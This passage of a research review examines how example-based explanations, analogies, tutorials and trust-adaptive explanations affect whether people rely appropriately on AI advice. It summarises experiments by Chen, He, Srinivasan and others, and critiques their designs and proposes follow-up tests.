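2. The other side distinguishes it. There was no deception this time, and reverse engineering is a new fact in the defendant's favour. This side can also cite a precedent that went the other way.
3. The first side plays down the differences. Bribery is as questionable as deception, and reverse engineering is just another way for the information to be available.

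The debate shows what someone would have to accept to justify the prediction from past cases, not how the AI reached it. A reader who thinks bribery is less serious than deception therefore knows where to object.

The paper proves that the defending side can always win if there is a suitable precedent to cite and each objection has a permitted reply. The rules permit the reply that a difference doesn't matter, so a win is not evidence that the prediction is right. A reader would learn more from how weak the replies are than from which side wins. The paper tests the method on three data sets but not on people, and recommends studies with human users. Legal practice also supports showing opposing cases. According to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), lawyers cite similar cases with a different outcome as well as those with the same one, to explain why one result was reached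 over the other.

### The think-aloud experiment

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) listened to 26 people think aloud while using an AI system's predictions. Half read census profiles and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five.

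After five practice cases, participants judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same 16 in a new order with the AI's predictions and explanations. Eight came with a feature-based explanation, either a bar chart of how much each fact had counted or coloured highlights on the words of the biography. The other eight came with an example-based explanation, which showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. In each set of eight, the AI was right on five and wrong on three.

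| Task | Person alone | AI alone | With feature-based explanations | With example-based explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With examples, people were more accurate on average than they or the AI had been alone. The improvement over working alone was significant for biographies (p = .04) and borderline for income (p = .07), while feature-based explanations brought no significant improvement. Chen and colleagues ask readers to treat these statistics as exploratory because the sample was small.

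When the paper's counts for both tasks are added together, people made more correct decisions with examples than with feature-based explanations only when the AI was wrong. In those cases, they made 34 correct decisions out of 78 with examples and 16 out of 78 with feature-based explanations. When the AI was right, they made 114 correct decisions out of 130 with each type of explanation.

The same counts give rough values for RSR and RAIR. With examples, people kept a right answer against wrong advice 63% of the time (RSR), compared with 42% with feature-based explanations. They corrected a wrong answer after right advice 62% of the time (RAIR), compared with 71% with feature-based explanations. Examples were therefore associated with less over-reliance and perhaps slightly more under-reliance. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those from other experiments, because people gave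 their first answers in an earlier round and often didn't remember them.

### How people overruled the AI

From the recordings, Chen and colleagues identified three ways in which people came to reject a prediction.

Some participants had a strong intuition about the answer. One ignored the AI's prediction because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods earn good money. Feature-based explanations seemed to interfere with such intuitions. Participants often scanned the highlighted words instead of reading the biography, and one complained that the highlights made them "think less".

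Others used what they knew about particular features to find fault with the explanation. With feature-based explanations, people sometimes rejected a correct prediction after disagreeing with the weight of a single feature. In six decisions, they abandoned a correct answer that the AI had also given, which never happened with examples. Examples could also teach people what to look for. One participant rejected the AI's answer of "teacher" after noticing that the person in the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did the professors in both examples.

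The last way was to notice signs that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case, the clearest being that it had been wrong about both similar cases. This was true in 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. People correctly overruled the AI in 20 of those 23 decisions. In the other 55 decisions where the AI was wrong, they were right only 14 times (25%), barely better than the 21% with feature-based explanations.

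Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing how the AI had done on similar cases, rather than from the similarity itself. This is a correlation, and the cases with two wrongly predicted neighbours may have been easier to get right for other reasons. But the think-aloud recordings also support this explanation, since nearly everyone whose own answer had been right grew more confident in it after seeing the AI's mistakes on both neighbours, and began to explain what the AI had got wrong.

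People need little knowledge of the subject to use a sign of this kind, so it could be useful to laypeople. The five participants who did worst alone, at 43.8%, reached 70.0% with examples and 52.5% with feature-based explanations. Some improvement was likely anyway, since people selected for a low score tend to do better the next time, but that doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds of explanation. Each person made eight decisions with each kind, so the gap amounts to seven decisions out of 40.

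Participants did not always recognise which explanations helped them. Eleven preferred feature-based explanations, though seven of them had done better with examples. Ten preferred examples, and five had no preference.

The experiment's sample was small, but a larger limitation is that no participants saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so the results can't show that examples are better than predictions alone. Examples may have helped people spot mistakes, or they may have had no effect while feature-based explanations made people worse at it. The participants were also unusual, since 73% had graduate degrees and most had often used machine learning. Thinking aloud probably made them pay more attention than a tired loan officer would.

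### When a similar case makes wrong advice more convincing

Examples had a less welcome effect in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, which did include a group with plain advice. In this study, 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs with help from an AI that was right about seven of them. The example-based explanation showed the two training photographs that the AI's network represented most similarly to the new one. Unlike the examples in Chen and colleagues' experiment, these photographs had no labels, so people could not see their true species or the AI's predictions for them.

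| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.89 | 66.9% |
| Feature-based | 0.33 | 0.84 | 65.5% |
| Example-based | 0.49 | 0.79 | 65.4% |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.73 | 63.4% |

People who saw examples accepted right advice 8 percentage points more often than people who saw plain advice, but they also gave up a right answer 10 points more often. Only the second difference was significant, and only when the researchers combined the two groups that saw examples. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging when to follow it.

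The choice of photographs probably explains this. For four of the five wrong predictions, both photographs showed the species that the AI had wrongly named. The program had picked them for their similarity to the bird being identified, so the resemblance that had caused the error looked like evidence for the prediction.

In the second part of the experiment, people had to guess the AI's answer from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both photographs matched its answer, people with examples guessed that answer 34 percentage points more often than people with feature-based explanations. Their ability to identify the AI's answer had not helped them avoid its mistakes in the first part.

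Expert knowledge may not protect people either. The paper cites an experiment by Morrison and co-authors in which bird experts were more easily misled when the examples fitted the AI's wrong answer. In other research, *Cases Are King* reports that how closely the old case matched the new one affected how convincing people found an explanation and how much they trusted the system. This reaction is sensible if the similarity is relevant to the outcome, but a reader who can judge only surface similarity cannot tell whether it is.

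A 2025 survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describes example-based explanations as persuasive and reports that they often increased reliance even on incorrect predictions. It also reports that individual explanations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing only the AI's confidence scores.

Recent research has not settled the matter. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, note that most studies have focused on feature-based explanations. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses an example-based explanation much like Chen and colleagues', with two neighbours, their true labels and the AI's predictions for them, but its participants are language models instructed to act as people in a reliance study. Such simulations may help researchers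 choose which explanations to test, but they can't show whether people would notice the AI's mistakes.

### What makes the difference

The labels are the most plausible reason why examples exposed the AI's mistakes in one experiment and made them seem correct in the other. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, in which examples did not improve decisions over feature-based explanations. That experiment showed only cases that the AI had predicted correctly, so no participant could have seen a warning that the AI might be wrong. But judging incomes and identifying birds are different tasks, and the participants also differed, so labels may not be the whole explanation.

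Even with labels, neighbours can expose a mistake only if the AI tends to fail on similar cases. If its errors are random, its record on two neighbours doesn't help predict whether it is right about the new case. Neighbours taken from the training data can also make an unreliable AI look accurate, because a flexible model can fit its training cases almost perfectly, including those it would have got wrong if they had been new. Designers could avoid this by taking neighbours from past cases kept out of the training data.

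The warning would also be rarer in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. If the AI were wrong about one case in five and, as in the experiment, 29% of its mistakes came with two wrongly predicted neighbours, a user would see the warning about once in 17 cases. The other 71% of its mistakes would come with at least one neighbour that it had predicted correctly. People who had learned to watch for the warning might take its absence as a sign that the prediction was correct.

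A better test would show three groups the same neighbours and vary only the information attached to them. The first group would see the neighbours alone, the second would also see the true outcomes, and the third would see both the outcomes and the AI's earlier predictions. A control group would see only the AI's advice. If Chen and colleagues' result depends on the AI's visible record, RSR should be highest in the third group, and the first group should do no better than the control group.

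## Why a better-understood explanation may not change reliance

Analogies did not make reliance more appropriate in either the loan experiments or the skin-lesion experiment. After the loan experiments, He and colleagues suggested that people overrate their own skill, and that analogies remind them that the system makes mistakes. Some participants complained that the analogies were silly and others that they were unnecessary, which suggests two other causes. A fluent analogy may also persuade people whether or not the advice is right. The table shows what to expect from each cause when a designer adds an analogy to an explanation.

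| Proposed cause | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| People overrate their own skill | No change | No change |
| The analogy is a vivid reminder of errors | Falls | Rises |
| A silly analogy lowers trust in the advice | Falls | Rises |
| People already understood the explanation | No change | No change |
| A fluent analogy persuades regardless | Rises | Falls |

Because the predictions overlap, RAIR and RSR alone aren't enough to identify the cause. Two causes could also cancel out, for example if analogies persuade some people and put others off.

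### Overrating one's own skill

People who think they are more accurate than the AI will keep their own answers however well they understand its explanation. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied this through the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it.

In the experiment, 249 people answered logic questions, each with a short argument and four possible answers. In one, a physician notes that few prescriptions for ulcer medicine are written in his country and concludes that people there get few ulcers. Participants had to pick the fact that would most strengthen his argument. They answered each question before and after seeing an AI system's advice.

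Participants answered two sets of six questions, and the AI was right on four questions in each set. After each set, they estimated how many of their final answers were right. Between the sets, everyone answered four more questions. Half of the participants did these as a tutorial, in which they saw the correct answer to each question and, if they had got it wrong, an explanation of why that answer was right and theirs was wrong. The other half got no feedback. In both groups, some participants saw the AI's advice with important phrases highlighted, which had no significant effect.

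The table compares people by how they judged their own score on the first set, before the tutorial.

| | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on the AI. The switch fraction and RAIR fit this conclusion, but RSR does not. If these people trusted their own answers too much, they should have kept their correct answers when the AI disagreed, which would have raised their RSR. Instead, they had the lowest RSR.

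How the researchers grouped participants also explains part of the result. If everyone guesses that they got four questions right, those who got three right count as overestimating themselves, and those who got five right count as underestimating themselves. The AI was usually right, so people who ignored it probably scored lower. That made them more likely to count as overestimating themselves, even if they rated themselves no higher than anyone else did. Low reliance may therefore have caused the overestimation rather than resulted from it.

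To test the tutorial, the researchers looked at the 87 people who took it after misjudging their score on the first set. On average, their estimates were off by 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after it. The table shows how their decisions changed from the first set to the second.

| | Underestimated at first (37 people) | Overestimated at first (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
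| Switch fraction | 0.47 → 0.48 | 0.31 → 0.36 |
| RAIR | 0.68 → 0.45 | 0.24 → 0.36 |
| RSR | 0.72 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.52 |

The tutorial seems to have helped people who had overestimated themselves and harmed those who had underestimated themselves. The second group's falls in accuracy, RAIR and RSR were significant, but none of the first group's improvements met the researchers' significance threshold of .0125. He et al. suggest that the people who did worse had become overconfident, or had lost faith in the AI after seeing it get two of the four tutorial questions wrong. But these people switched to the AI's answer as often as before, which counts against both explanations.

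Luck could produce the same pattern. People who do unusually well on six questions are more likely to have underestimated their score, and will probably do worse on the next six with or without a tutorial. The reverse applies to people who do unusually badly. The improvement in self-estimates could also be due to luck, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was accurate.

A fair test would compare these people with similar people who got no feedback on the four questions. The paper does not report that comparison, although the data are public. Among all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on any measure of reliance or accuracy on the second set.

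People may also reject good advice because they underrate the AI. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a system that was right on eight reviews out of ten. Participants did not know this figure, and estimated on average that the AI had been right on 5.8. Their average estimate of their own performance was more accurate, at about 6.5 correct final answers compared with a true average of 6.4.

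Participants may have judged the AI by how often it agreed with them. In a yes/no task, a person who is right half the time will agree with about half of an AI's advice, even if the AI is nearly perfect, as long as its errors are unrelated to theirs. Consistent with this, the least accurate quarter of participants gave the AI the lowest estimate, 4.7 out of ten, while the most accurate quarter gave it 6.9.

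Researchers could test whether analogies fail to change reliance because people overrate their own skill. Participants would decide twenty cases alone, and a random half of the participants would then see their own score and the AI's score on those cases. Some participants in each half would then see an analogy for the AI's accuracy. If overrating their skill is the obstacle, the analogy should change reliance only among participants who saw the scores.

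### A vivid reminder of errors

If an analogy reminds people of errors, they should reject more advice, both correct and incorrect, but reliance did not fall significantly in the loan experiments. Such reminders also can't easily explain why RAIR was lower with analogies in the skin-lesion experiment, because comparing a streak to a beak has nothing to do with errors.

In the hotel-review experiment, He and colleagues hoped to teach people to judge an AI's advice critically by showing them its errors in detail. Between two sets of ten reviews, 177 participants did a debugging exercise with eight other reviews. For each review, they saw the AI's advice, with ten words coloured by how strongly each counted towards genuine or fake. They corrected the colours they thought were wrong, judged whether the advice was right, and saw feedback on both. The remaining participants treated the same eight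 reviews as ordinary cases.

The exercise did not improve reliance. Afterward, people switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%. RAIR fell from 0.38 to 0.30, so under-reliance got worse. RSR fell from 0.64 to 0.61, so over-reliance did not improve. Accuracy fell significantly, from 67% to 63%. However, the changes from the first set to the second did not differ significantly between people who did the exercise and people who didn't, so some of the decline may have come from tiredness or harder reviews.

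If the exercise had made people fall back on their own answers, RSR should have risen. But the AI was wrong on only two reviews in each set, so a small rise would have been hard to detect. The exercise also made the AI look less accurate than it was, because it was right on only half of the debugging reviews. Even so, people's average estimate of its accuracy hardly changed, from about 6.0 out of ten to 5.9.

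He and colleagues think a bad first impression may have reduced participants' reliance on the AI. Some participants began with the debugging reviews where the AI did worst, and their RAIR fell from 0.43 to 0.29. But the order of the reviews made no significant difference, so this explanation is tentative.

A better test for analogies would describe the same accuracy as either a success rate or a failure rate. Some people would read that the system is right as often as a particular basketball player makes a free throw, and others that it is wrong as often as the player misses. Two more groups would read the same rates without the analogy. If the analogy reduces reliance by vividly reminding people of errors, it should do so mainly when it is about missing. If it reduces reliance because people find the basketball comparison silly, it should do so in both versions.

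### An analogy that seems silly

People who find an analogy silly may conclude that the AI is poor too and so rely on it less, because people tend to follow an AI less when they trust it less. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI. Each person made thirty decisions, and after each one they saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

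Doctors who disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis rejected it 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The correlation between trust and switching ranged from .80 to .95 across the two tasks. These figures compare averages for each level of trust, which hides most of the variation between individual decisions.

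It is less clear whether silly analogies reduce trust enough to matter. In both the loan and skin-lesion experiments, people's opinions of the analogies had no clear link to how much they relied on the AI.

Research on persuasion offers some indirect evidence. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) pooled experiments that compared metaphors with literal language. Metaphors had no detectable effect on how competent the communicator seemed (r = −.01) or on judgements of their character (r = −.02). However, these averages could hide harm from the worst metaphors.

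Researchers could test this cause by showing people the same advice with either a sensible or a silly analogy. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) designed a similar comparison to study how accurate people thought an image classifier was, using explanations that did or did not fit human logic. Researchers testing analogies should also measure reliance, and could tell some participants that a copywriter wrote the analogies. If silly analogies do harm by making the AI look foolish, they should do less harm when people blame the copywriter.

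### An explanation that was already clear

If people already understand that a system is right three times out of four, an analogy for this figure gives them more to read without any new information to act on. This fits the loan experiments fairly well, though it doesn't explain why the group with analogies was less accurate.

This account fits the skin-lesion experiment less well. If the analogy added nothing to the plain sentence, reliance should have stayed the same, but RAIR was lower with the analogy. That difference may be partly due to chance.

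Many participants may also have skipped the analogies, so a better experiment would check that people read the analogy and measure their understanding before and after it.

Explaining something that people often misunderstand would also help. Suppose a system flags 10% of harmless lesions as malignant. Many people would think that 10% of its warnings are false. But if 20 lesions in 1,000 are malignant and the system catches 18 of them, it also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so 84% of its warnings are false. Comparing the system to an oversensitive car alarm could help people understand why most of its warnings are false.

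A study could ask participants to estimate how many of the next 100 warnings will be correct, show them either the analogy or a plain sentence of the same length, and ask for a second estimate before they make their decisions. If the analogy improves both their estimates and their reliance, earlier analogies may have failed because they explained what people already knew. If it improves only their estimates, something other than understanding must be keeping their reliance from improving.

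### A fluent analogy that persuades regardless

An analogy could also make advice more convincing without helping anyone judge it, so that people accept more right advice and more wrong advice.

Metaphors are, on average, slightly more persuasive than literal language. Sopory and Dillard found an average effect on attitudes of r = .07, and a later meta-analysis of experiments from 2001 to 2015 found a similar effect, r = .09. In some experiments, metaphors made no difference or made a text less persuasive. An experiment would need about 800 people per group to detect an effect of .07 reliably. The loan and skin-lesion experiments had about 100 or fewer per group, so both could easily have missed an effect of this size.

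The effect rose to r = .42 when a message about something familiar used a single, novel metaphor near the beginning and did not extend it. Explanations of AI rarely meet these conditions. In the skin-lesion experiment, people saw several analogies per image, all about unfamiliar features, which may be why the analogies did not seem to persuade them more than the plain sentence did.

The doctoral thesis *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) suggests that analogies may also cause over-reliance by making people feel that they understand more than they do. Psychologists call this feeling the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people may believe they know how a zip works until they try to explain it step by step. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chromik and co-authors found this illusion in people who had read explanations of AI.

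The evidence that analogies give people a false sense of understanding is mixed. Analogies raised the confidence of Shao and colleagues' students more reliably than their accuracy, but did not make participants in the loan experiment feel that they understood the AI better. Researchers could test for this false sense of understanding by asking some people to write down how the AI reached its answer before they make their final decision. If it causes over-reliance, these people should accept wrong advice less often than the others.

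Persuasion is most harmful when the explanation is wrong, because the analogy repeats the error. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI counted the word "Monaco" as a sign that one review was fake, while the researchers considered the word neutral. A writer could add that the name of a hotel gives away a fake review as a price tag gives away a new coat. Readers can easily confirm the part about the coat, which makes the bad reason easier to accept even though it provides no evidence about the review.

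Researchers could write equally fluent analogies for sound and faulty explanations to test whether analogies help people understand the AI's reasons or only persuade them. People should become better at rejecting faulty explanations if the analogies improve understanding, but should accept more of both kinds if the analogies only persuade.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested separate remedies for under-reliance and over-reliance. When a person's trust fell below 5 out of 10, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer. When trust rose above 8, it gave a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. For example, it might say that the symptoms suggest bronchitis but mention another possible illness. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation in advance.

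The researchers first tested supporting explanations and counter-explanations separately, with 30 people per group for the science questions and 20 doctors per group for the diagnoses. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. The sum of under- and over-reliance fell in both cases, so any increase in the opposite error was smaller than the reduction.

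The most quoted result, a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance, refers to this sum. It is the largest reduction for supporting explanations across three settings, and applies only to moments of low trust. The smallest reduction was 9%.

Supporting explanations and counter-explanations both helped less when people saw them for every decision, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. For both the science questions and the diagnoses, people were most accurate when the AI used both kinds, each at the appropriate level of trust.

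Slowing people down also reduced over-reliance. In another test with science questions, people with high trust made better decisions when they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before making a final decision. This suggests that they had been accepting some advice without thinking. When trust was low, displaying "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice did not help. People who doubt an AI may need a reason to reconsider their answer as well as more time.

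The researchers also tested the method using a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people per group. The table compares the results with those of the tutorial and the debugging exercise. Under-reliance is 1 − RAIR and over-reliance is 1 − RSR, both as percentages.

| Remedy | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial, people who had overestimated themselves | 76% → 64% | 71% → 48% |
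| Tutorial, people who had underestimated themselves | 32% → 55% | 28% → 70% |
| Debugging exercise | 62% → 70% | 36% → 39% |
| Language model, supporting explanation at low trust | 65% → 44% | – |
| Language model, counter-explanation at high trust | – | 56% → 42% |

The language-model results are more convincing because they compare people with and without the remedy, while the figures for the tutorial and the debugging exercise compare the same people before and after. The language-model remedy also seems to have improved people's judgement, not just changed how much they relied on advice. When their trust was low or high, people without the remedy followed correct advice 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With the remedy, the gap was 31.8 points.

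The comparison is still not fully random. The researchers assigned people to groups at random but analysed only the moments when trust was low or high, and the explanations may have affected which people reached those levels. For instance, a supporting explanation might quickly raise the trust of less sceptical people, leaving mostly more sceptical ones in the low-trust data.

The method would also be hard to use outside a laboratory. People had to rate their trust after every decision, and their trust depended partly on being told the correct answer each time. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from things like the AI's recent accuracy, but their estimates were poor at detecting low or high trust.

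No one seems to have timed analogies in this way. An analogy for a system's accuracy is meant to correct under-reliance, so it could be shown only when trust is low. When trust is high, a comparison that reminds people of the system's errors might be useful. But even a well-timed analogy for overall accuracy would not give a doctor reasons to check against the patient's symptoms, as Srinivasan and Thomason's explanations did.
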